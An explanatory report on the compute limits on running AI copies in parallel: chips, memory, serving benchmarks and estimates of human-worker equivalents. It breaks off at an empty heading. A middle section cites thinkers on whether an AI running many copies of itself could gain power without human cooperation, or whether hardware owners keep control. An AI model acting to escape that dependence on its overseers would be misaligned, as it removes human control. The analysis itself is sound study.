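# Compute limits on how many AI instances could run in parallel

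## What limits the number of AI copies that can run at once?

The number of AI copies that can run at once depends on hardware. An AI model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. But running a copy requires specialised chips, and electricity to power them for as long as the work lasts. The world has a finite number of these chips, so it can run only a finite number of copies. Researchers estimate that number to judge how much work AI could do, and how much an AI system, or the people who own the machines, could do without anyone else's help.

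### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting one token after another. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a US government commission on China, defines a token as a unit of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. Most parameters are "weights", and people in the field often use the two words interchangeably.

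Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting its parameters until its predictions are good. The main phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Running the finished model is called inference. A developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows. The research group Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many" and contrasts it with human workers, who must each be educated separately.

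An instance is one running session of a model. An agent is an instance that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents resemble workers more than other instances do, because they can work for hours without a person typing.

The calculations run on accelerators, chips designed to do the many simultaneous arithmetic operations that AI requires. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series as the leading examples. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The advertised speed is a theoretical maximum. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the share of the maximum they achieve is called their utilisation. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference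 at OpenAI. "Compute" is the general word for all this capacity, including the chips and the memory, networking and power they need to work.

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them means little. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's performance with that of Nvidia's H100, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The unit is a little misleading here because it measures arithmetic, and running a model also takes memory and fast links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw compute grew only 2.6 times.

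### Why copying is free and running is not

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, published the parameters for anyone to download. At half a byte each, its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that running a model requires holding its weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and expensive memory attached to an accelerator. To produce each token, the chips move weights from this memory into their arithmetic circuits and do the multiplications and additions. Each session also builds up a KV cache, a stored record of what the instance has read and written so far, so the chips don't have to reprocess the whole text for every token. For a Kimi K2.6 session with 8,000 tokens of input, the cache takes about 280 megabytes, and it grows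 as the session gets longer.

Many sessions can share one copy of the weights, because a single pass through them can produce the next token for many sessions together. Each session keeps only its own cache. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, which is enough for 26 separate copies of the Kimi file and little else. With one shared copy, the same rack can serve hundreds of sessions. Epoch AI calculated that, ignoring real-world inefficiency, the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 sessions of modest length are running. Beyond that, the arithmetic circuits are fully used, and each extra session slows down all the others.

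An operator can usually run more instances by letting each one run more slowly, until the memory for caches runs out. This also makes the word "copy" ambiguous. In its discussion of training, Epoch AI uses "instance" for a served copy of a model, which needs a few dozen GPUs and can be shared by many users. Here, an instance is a single session, which may occupy only a small fraction of one chip.

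An extra session costs little while a machine has spare capacity, but once the machine is full, the next session needs more hardware. An H100 cost $34,000 when Nvidia released it in 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven. Money is not always enough to get more chips, since leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more than they can buy. While chips are this scarce, every instance uses capacity that somebody wanted for another purpose.

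### The basic equation

Estimates of how many AI workers could exist nearly all come down to one division:

number of workers = available compute ÷ compute per worker

The number of human-equivalent workers that can run at once is N = C / c, where C is the compute available over some period and c is the compute needed for one such worker over the same period. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person. C and c can be measured in FLOP or tokens, as long as both use the same unit. Epoch AI divides the number of tokens that OpenAI's hardware could process in a day by the number that would correspond to one person's working day.

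As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Many models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. The rule leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the session.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company owns 1,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them at 20% utilisation. Its model has 100 billion active parameters. Each instance writes 50 tokens per second, and the model needs 1 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day.

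| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful compute | 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.2 | 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Compute per token | 2 × 100 billion | 2 × 10^11 FLOP |
| Tokens per second, whole fleet | 2 × 10^17 ÷ 2 × 10^11 | 1 million |
| Instances running at once | 1 million ÷ 50 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per day, whole fleet | 1 million × 86,400 seconds | 86.4 billion |
| Human-equivalent workers | 86.4 billion ÷ 1 million | 86,400 |

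The company's 20,000 instances can do the work of 86,400 people, because each one generates a person's daily million tokens in about five and a half hours and runs around the clock. If the model needed 10 million tokens for the same day's work, perhaps because it tried several approaches and discarded most of them, the same 20,000 instances on the same chips would match only 8,640 people.

Real estimates are just as sensitive to their assumptions, and nobody knows the value of c with any precision. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI ran from 400,000 to around 300 million workers.

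More chips raise C and can also lower c, because a company can spend the extra compute on training a better model that does the same work with less inference. In Epoch AI's formula, output is proportional to I × T^a, where I is the compute spent on inference, T is the compute spent on training, and a is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If a is exactly 1, doubling inference compute alone doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because training can substitute for inference only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Within that range, a count that holds c fixed will understate how much work a growing stock of chips can do.

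### Capacity, output and permission

A claim that "a million copies could run" may be about capacity, output or permission, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Capacity is the number of instances that the hardware can sustain at a tolerable speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures this by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents on a set of machines and finding the largest number of agents that can run at once while meeting its targets for response time and writing speed. Dividing that number by the power drawn gives agents per megawatt.

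Output is the amount of useful work that the running instances do. The equation accounts for it through c, which is meaningful only for tasks the model can do. If a model cannot do a job at all, running more instances will not help. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate of "digital workers" is not a count of the people whose jobs AI could do, because AI systems cannot yet fully substitute for humans. The equation also assumes that twice as many instances do twice as much work. That is plausible for answering customers' emails, but much less so for a project in which every instance is waiting for the same experiment to finish.

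The equation does not include permission. A data centre might have room for a million instances while its owner authorises only ten. Running a model requires both the model file and hardware, and different people may control them. The USCC glossary describes closed models as ones that users can reach only through the developer's own interface or an approved connection to it. The developer can therefore cut users off. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the developer's consent to each use, but still needs hardware. Some developers own their hardware and others rent it from specialised providers. Below, "compute owner" means whoever can physically or legally decide what runs on a given set of accelerators.

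### Why the number matters

Much of the interest in the number of copies is economic. The stock of AI chips can double in a year, which no country's population can do, so if AI could fully replace human labour, the workforce could grow far faster than it ever has. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the same idea to a single company in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Firms today struggle to hire and train good people, but a firm whose best engineer was an AI could buy compute to run more copies of that engineer.

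The number of copies also affects how much power AI systems could have. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky argued that machines of merely human intelligence could become enormously influential if the world's hardware could run tens or hundreds of billions of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" as, among other things, a system whose training hardware could be repurposed to run "millions of instances" of it, each faster than a person. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

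The number of copies matters because individual intelligence seems to give rather little power. Katja Grace's essay on the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), compares a Stone Age genius, Alice, with an average American today, Bob. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, thanks to knowledge that other people accumulated and to the banks, firms and networks through which they coordinate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists alive, working on it. Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to achieve what a society achieves, unless it is itself "a society-scale entity".

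An ambitious person needs followers, staff and suppliers, any of whom can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI that could run enough copies of itself might fill many of those roles with them and need far fewer people. But it would still need machines to run on, and somebody owns those machines. Grace thinks it is plausible that humans will own and run AI systems and keep the proceeds of the systems' work.

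The question is whether scarce compute keeps an AI dependent on the consent of the people who own the hardware, as an ambitious person depends on the cooperation of others. The owners would have both the machines and the copies. Amodei fears that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones "without needing any other humans to cooperate". If copies can replace staff for an AI, they may also replace staff for whoever controls the data centre, and it is unclear how much the owners would still need anyone else.

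## How many AI agents can one chip or one megawatt serve?

In tests during 2026, one AI chip served from one to about 57 coding agents, and one megawatt served from about 800 to more than 60,000. The results vary because the tests used different models, chips and session lengths, and required different speeds for each agent. Memory explains much of the variation, because a chip generating text usually reaches the limits of its memory capacity or memory speed long before it reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed.

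### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A session starts with prefill, in which the model processes its input, such as the user's request, the developer's instructions and any attached files. All of this text is available at the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. They save the results in the KV cache. The model then writes its answer in the decode stage, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. An agent alternates between the two stages. For example, it writes a short command to open a file, waits for the contents, prefills the new text and writes again.

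Both stages take roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*. Each token therefore takes about 98 billion FLOP. Nvidia's B300 chip has a theoretical maximum of about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, which would be enough for 46,000 tokens per second, but its actual rate in decode is far lower.

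The obstacle is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its arithmetic circuits. A B300 moves about 8 terabytes per second, and its circuits could do roughly 560 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. When a chip serves a single session and each weight takes up half a byte, every byte contains two parameters and requires only 4 FLOP of work, so the circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Prefill doesn't have this problem, because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to thousands of input tokens.

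Eight B300s running at their theoretical maximum could prefill 100,000 tokens in about a quarter of a second, leaving aside the extra arithmetic that long texts require. Writing 100,000 tokens at 30 per second takes nearly an hour. Kipply's blog post *Transformer Inference Arithmetic* (2022) uses this kind of reasoning to build a very simple model of response times, which fit real measurements well.

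### Sharing the weights and filling the memory

Operators use the idle circuits by batching, which means running many sessions on each pass through the weights. As long as reading the weights takes most of the time, adding sessions increases total output almost proportionally and slows each session only slightly.

KV caches limit how many sessions a chip can serve at once, because at every step the chip must read each session's own cache as well as the model's weights. The caches also take up memory, and they grow quickly as agents accumulate text. In one set of recorded agent sessions, Nvidia (2026) found that the median length rose from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

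When the fast memory is full, an operator can refuse new sessions, move some caches to slower memory, or delete them and repeat the prefill later. When Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with 384 sessions on eight B300s, the system found 91% of the input in the HBM cache and another 1.4% in the server's ordinary memory. With 196 sessions on eight Nvidia B200s, which have a third less HBM, the HBM share fell to 73%, and nearly 20% came from ordinary memory. On the older H200, relying on ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

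### DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s

A server with eight B300s has about 2.2 terabytes of HBM. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each, which leaves about 1.4 terabytes for everything else. Quilici and colleagues report that the HBM in this setup holds about 43 million tokens of KV cache. That is enough for 430 sessions of 100,000 tokens, or 54 per chip.

Dividing the free memory by 43 million tokens gives at most 33 kilobytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes per session. The true size may be smaller because the serving software also uses some of that memory. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of memory and hold 22 million tokens. The weights take up 800 gigabytes on either server, so the server with 50% more memory has room for nearly twice as many sessions.

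The eight B300s can together read about 64 terabytes per second. Suppose that each decoding step reads all the weights and all the caches once, and that nothing else takes any time. With n sessions running:

time per step = (800 GB + n × 3.3 GB) ÷ 64,000 GB per second

| Sessions of 100,000 tokens | Time per step | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
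| 100 | 17.7 ms | 56 | 5,600 |
| 200 | 22.9 ms | 44 | 8,700 |
| 430 (memory full) | 34.9 ms | 29 | 12,300 |

At 430 sessions, the arithmetic for one step would take little more than a millisecond, so decode alone leaves the arithmetic circuits almost unused. Prefilling new input uses some of the idle capacity.

Real servers never reach their full bandwidth, and their chips lose time exchanging data with one another. But DeepSeek's recent models save time by reading only selected parts of the cache for each token. If reading the caches took no time, every session could run at up to 80 tokens per second, regardless of how many sessions fit in memory.

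### Speed against numbers

Every operator has to trade the speed of each session against the server's total output. In the table, going from 100 sessions to 430 halves the speed of each session but more than doubles total output.

Measured results show the same tradeoff over a much wider range. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results from the industry consortium MLCommons for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack-scale system. With five requests running at once, each received 161 tokens per second, and nine in ten got their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, each received 32 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose to 9.2 seconds. Total output rose about sixtyfold because the system ran about 300 times as many requests, each at a fifth of the speed.

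The number of agents a chip can serve depends on how fast each agent must run. A programmer watching an agent work will notice a nine-second wait at every step, but the same wait is acceptable for an agent that runs overnight. Quilici and colleagues list very long-running agents among the uses for the slow, high-output settings. When each step of a job depends on the last, however, a slow agent finishes the job later, and adding more slow agents does not speed it up.

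### Fitting more agents on the same chips

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few blocks of parameters, called experts, are active for each token. It uses about 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, so it needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of a model that uses all of them. The design doesn't save memory. Different tokens use different experts, and a large batch uses nearly every expert at every step, so the chips must keep all of them ready.

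Operators can spread the experts over dozens of chips, so that each chip stores only a few and applies them to tokens from a very large batch. The chips then need fast links to exchange tokens. In *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), the investment firm Wing cites a test of B200 chips running an earlier model, DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that linked 72 of them.

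Lower numerical precision saves memory. At one byte per parameter instead of half a byte, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 1.6 terabytes and would not fit on eight B200s. Eight B300s would have room for about 190 sessions instead of 430. Rounding too coarsely makes the model's answers worse, so testers have to check quality as well as speed.

Designers can also shrink the session's stored record. Quilici and colleagues explain that some layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replace the usual mechanism with one that, in theory, needs the same amount of memory however long the session gets.

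Prefix caching matters especially for agents. It keeps the KV cache from one turn to the next, so the chips prefill only the new text. If a session grew steadily from 5,000 tokens to 131,000 over 200 turns, the chips would prefill about 131,000 tokens in all with prefix caching, compared with about 13.6 million without it.

Agents do a lot of this rereading. In *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, Downing (2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Most of what the agents read was text they had already processed.

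The saving depends on sending each session back to the chips that hold its cache. Quilici and colleagues tested a layout for the model MiniMax M3 in which each of four chip groups kept a private cache. If a 300,000-token session was sent to the wrong group, the system had to recompute all of it. With 32 sessions, the system found only 29% of the input in its caches, although 96% was reusable in theory. With 40 sessions, it produced 40% less output than a simpler layout.

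Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the guesses up to the first mistake. The checking uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps most when batches are small. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for one B200 server and must be split between servers. Until recently, the serving software could not combine speculative decoding with one of the main methods of splitting the model, and Quilici and colleagues found that the B200 did far worse than a rival AMD chip as a result.

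When prefill and decode share the same chips, one long new prompt can delay every session that is generating text. Operators can avoid this by giving each stage its own chips and sending the finished cache from one group to the other. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, Nvidia's most competitive setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on this split. AMD's version brought only slight gains at high throughput and reduced performance when the aim was a fast response. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) goes further and argues for mixing different kinds of hardware, because agents' tasks vary widely in the memory and bandwidth they need per unit of arithmetic.

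Software can change a chip's capacity as much as a new generation of hardware can. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per chip in February 2026, and at 3,660 by May, after three changes to an open-source program. Any measurement of agents per chip therefore applies only to the software the chip was running at the time.

### What the benchmarks found

The most direct measurements come from AA-AgentPerf, the test of recorded coding sessions that Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026. The recorded agents fix problems in public software projects over as many as 200 turns. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000, according to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The test does not run the agents' tools. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes simulated pauses of up to five seconds, with a median of about one second.

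For the launch results, the testers doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then searched for the exact limit. The speed targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. At least three quarters of requests had to reach the target speed, and 95% had to receive their first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds, respectively. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the launch figures at the slowest speed. The last column comes from dividing those figures.

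| System | Agents per megawatt | Chip power per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2,594 | 385 watts |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 | 282 watts |
| Nvidia B300, single server | 21,053 | 47 watts |
| Nvidia GB300, 72-chip rack | 61,354 | 16 watts |

Nvidia reports that each GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents and each H200 can serve 1.4. At that rate, a full GB300 rack would serve about 4,100 agents. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis expected the results to rise as vendors submitted more configurations.

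Artificial Analysis counts only the power used by the accelerators and their memory, not by CPUs, networking or cooling, so a data centre with a one-megawatt supply would serve fewer agents than the table suggests. The 72 accelerators drew about 67 kilowatts by this measure, whereas a whole GB300 rack has a rated maximum of roughly 135 kilowatts. Using the rack's rated maximum, the launch result would be about 31,000 agents per megawatt, still without cooling.

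The table also exaggerates the differences between the chips themselves. Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 systems for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and MI355X itself and warned that those two might have more room for improvement.

Artificial Analysis no longer uses agents per megawatt as its main result. It now plots a system's total throughput against the speed of each agent. This throughput includes input tokens retrieved from cache, so it is much higher than the rate at which the agents write tokens.

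AgentX, released by the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, tests longer sessions. It is based on 393 of the firm's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* says the published recordings omit the text and code but preserve the length and timing of each request, the reuse of earlier text and the launch of subagents, which are short-lived helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. In the DeepSeek V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, and one in ten had more than 272,000.

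The 384 sessions on eight B300s came to 48 per chip, even though sessions this long take several times as much memory as those in AA-AgentPerf. That number is not comparable with the AA-AgentPerf results because AgentX follows the original timing of the requests, including pauses, and the 384 sessions did not have to meet a fixed speed. AA-AgentPerf keeps every agent busy apart from short tool delays.

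Larger models sharply reduce the number of queries a chip or megawatt can serve at once. Nvidia reports that 48 GB300s running Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second or more served 48 simultaneous queries with a power allotment of 60 kilowatts. That is one per chip, or 800 per megawatt. In provisional results, 32 of the newer Rubin chips served 1,024 queries with about 101 kilowatts, which is 32 per chip, or roughly 10,000 per megawatt.

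Kimi K3 may be a better proxy than DeepSeek V4 Pro for the strongest closed models. Their developers do not publish parameter counts, but Quilici and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 are in the same size range as Kimi K3. If they are right, applying the DeepSeek V4 Pro figures to the best available AI will overestimate how many agents the same hardware can serve, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

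The advantage of newer chips also depends on the speed an operator wants. At 50 tokens per second on Kimi K3, Nvidia's Rubin system had about 11 times the GB300's output per kilowatt. At 160 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Pro in AgentX, Nvidia puts the gap at up to 30 times per megawatt. Older hardware can run a large model slowly for many users or quickly for very few, and it falls furthest behind when the operator wants to serve many users quickly.

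### An index of inference performance

FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. A GB300 chip has between 1.7 and 2.5 times the H200's 8-bit arithmetic, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, yet it served 41 times as many agents in AA-AgentPerf. Some of that gap comes from tuning, but the hardware advantages also compound. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so even with 4-bit weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro would leave only 0.3 terabytes for session caches. In a GB300 rack, 72 chips can share one set of experts and use nearly all the remaining memory for session caches.

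Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, to capture such differences. The index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It scores each chip as a multiple of the GB300, much as the older H100-equivalent is a multiple of the H100. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales and is the source of the growth figure for agent capacity.

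The GB300 is a convenient unit, but its lead over other chips varies by model. On MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar than Nvidia's 72-chip racks, partly because the racks' software was not yet well tuned. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, report that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat the GB300 on cost per token in some tests. A single score per chip averages over these differences, so it suits estimates for the world's stock of chips better than estimates for one company running one model.

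## How much computing equals one human worker?

There is no agreed figure for how much computing it takes to do one person's work. The usual methods start from the computation in a human brain, the speed at which people handle words, the tokens a model uses on a task, or the price of renting chips, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. For the same company's chips, they range from about 350,000 workers to 570 million.

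### One fleet, one day

The methods are easier to compare when applied to the same supply of computing, here Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP of useful work per day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably took 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

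Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens each. Software that calls the model directly might add another quarter. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so Epoch's estimate is at least plausible. OpenAI has far more computing now, but that doesn't change how the methods compare.

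### Brain computation

In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on how much computing it takes to match the human brain. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough. An H100 chip has a theoretical maximum of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so by this measure one fully used H100 roughly equals one brain.

Carlsmith was very uncertain about how much computing it takes to match the brain. One of his methods counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses, perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He put the chance that the true requirement exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s at below 10%.

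At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP per day would run about 116,000 brains around the clock, or enough for about 350,000 eight-hour working days. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would give between 35 million and 3,500 working days.

The larger problem is that the estimate does not describe any existing model. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to match the brain with the right software, and warned that such software may be very hard to create. A GPT-5 session writing 50 tokens per second uses between 5 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.5% to 3% of his figure for the brain. The brain method would therefore count 33 to 200 of these sessions as one person, regardless of how well they did the work. The method is a reasonable starting point for a future system that nobody can test yet, but for a model that people can test, it leaves out the best evidence,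 which is the model's measured performance.

### Word rates

A language model's output consists of words, so another approach is to ask how many words a person gets through in a day. People type at about 52 words per minute on average and read at about 238. Epoch AI preferred a speed for thinking, on the grounds that people think much more than they speak or write, and used 380 words per minute. Over eight hours, that is:

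380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 79 million workers. Using typing speed instead would give 570 million. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario for the near future of AI, describes 500 words per second as 50 times human thinking speed. That implies 10 words per second for one person, which would lower the count to 49 million.

The rates differ because they describe different activities. Typing speed leaves out nearly all the thought behind the words. Reading speed is closer to a model's input than to its output, and chips process input much more efficiently, so a count based on reading should use the number of tokens the models read. Thinking speed avoids both problems, but much of what people do at work doesn't involve thinking in sentences.

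All of these rates also assume that one model token is worth as much as one human token. Epoch AI points out that the relative value depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a translator's thinking time, but it needs far more on other tasks.

### Task matching

Researchers can also give a model a job that people have done and count the tokens it uses. METR, which tests AI systems, has timed skilled people on a large set of software tasks, such as finding the fault in a program. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day therefore corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily supply of tokens corresponds to 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

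This is the best method for existing models because the token count includes false starts and long-winded reasoning. But the tasks are all software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often cite METR's software engineering results as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

It is also risky to estimate the tokens needed for an eight-hour project by multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI does not increase evenly with the time a task takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for the models. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it increases much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30.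 Fithian measured success rates, not tokens, but the results suggest that one eight-hour project may not be equivalent to eight one-hour tasks.

In METR's 2024 experiments with RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per eight-hour run, according to figures quoted by the blogger caseymilkweed in *Compute as People*. Counting only output, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would cover 38 million such runs a day, but this leaves out the computing needed to read the input, which was 58 times as long as the output. An eight-hour run also doesn't necessarily produce eight hours' worth of human work.

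### Cost

caseymilkweed converts chips into workers through prices. In METR's study, about $80 of model use at the developers' listed prices seemed to match 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 per hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that, so half an hour on the chip equals one hour of expert work. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents provide about 11.5 million chip-hours a day, which would buy 23 million hours of labour, or 2.9 million eight-hour days.

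This method's result depends on prices, which can change when the work does not. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour, the same $6 would pay for two chip-hours, and the count would fall from 2.9 million workers to 720,000 even though the chips and model were the same. The listed price of a token also includes any profit the developer makes.

Cost comparisons restate the evidence from task matching in dollars, so they don't add support for it. For an hour-long task, Epoch AI compares a cost of $1 to $10 for GPT-5 with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. It calculates the GPT-5 cost by multiplying its token range by a price of $10 per million tokens.

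These conversions also go out of date quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Someone who always uses the best model may see no such saving. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens, four times the GPT-5 price (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). If it used as many tokens as GPT-5 did, an hour-long task would cost $4 to $40, though a better model may well need fewer.

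### The same chips, counted eight ways

| Method | One person's eight-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Chip rental at Amazon's price | 4 H100-hours | 2.9 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Thinking, 600 words per minute | 384,000 tokens | 49 million |
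| Thinking, 380 words per minute | 240,000 tokens | 79 million |
| Reading, 238 words per minute | 152,000 tokens | 125 million |
| Typing, 52 words per minute | 33,000 tokens | 570 million |

The hardware is the same in every row, so none of this spread comes from uncertainty about it. Epoch AI combined the 380-word rate with the METR tasks to reach its median of 7 million. For 2025 models, the task-based rows deserve the most weight because only they use evidence of work that a model completed. They still span a tenfold range and apply only to software.

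### Hours and speed

A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and an agent can work all of them. An agent that runs nonstop at a person's pace therefore does the work of 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, uses this factor to estimate that 30 to 170 million agents running nonstop would supply the weekly hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

The factor of 4.2 applies to a count of agents. The table's figures are based on the chips' output over a full 24 hours, so they already include a factor of 24 ÷ 8 = 3. They still need a factor of 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 to account for weekends, but multiplying them by 4.2 would count the nights twice.

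Speed can cause the same mistake. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 tokens in an hour, about six times as many as a person thinking at 380 words per minute. An estimate based on the number of agents has to adjust for this difference, but one based on the number of tokens already accounts for it.

How much faster an agent is than a person also depends on the work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts agents' output at 10 to 100 times a person's for code and documents, so 6.8 million agents might match 68 to 680 million people. It gives them no advantage in work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop software. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often as people did on OSWorld, a test of such work. But research on the test found that agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and that later steps take longer than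 earlier ones.

Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 will run 2.5 times as fast for double the price. If the higher price reflects the extra capacity used, a fleet running in this fast mode would produce half as many tokens and support half as many workers, but each job would finish in 40% of the time.

### Quality per token

Word rates need a correction for the quality of a model's tokens. Let S be the number of tokens the chips produce in a day, h the number a person gets through in a working day, and q the amount of work that one model token does compared with one human token. Then:

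number of workers = S × q ÷ h

With S at 19 trillion and h at 240,000, a q of 1 gives 79 million workers. If the model needs ten tokens to do the work of one human token, q is 0.1 and the count drops to 7.9 million. A q of 0.01 gives 790,000. Dividing by q instead of multiplying is an easy mistake, and it makes a worse model appear to supply a bigger workforce.

The METR tasks give a rough idea of q. GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day's work, compared with 240,000 for a person, so q was between 0.03 and 0.3 on those tasks. A count based on task matching therefore already includes this correction.

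### Failures and retries

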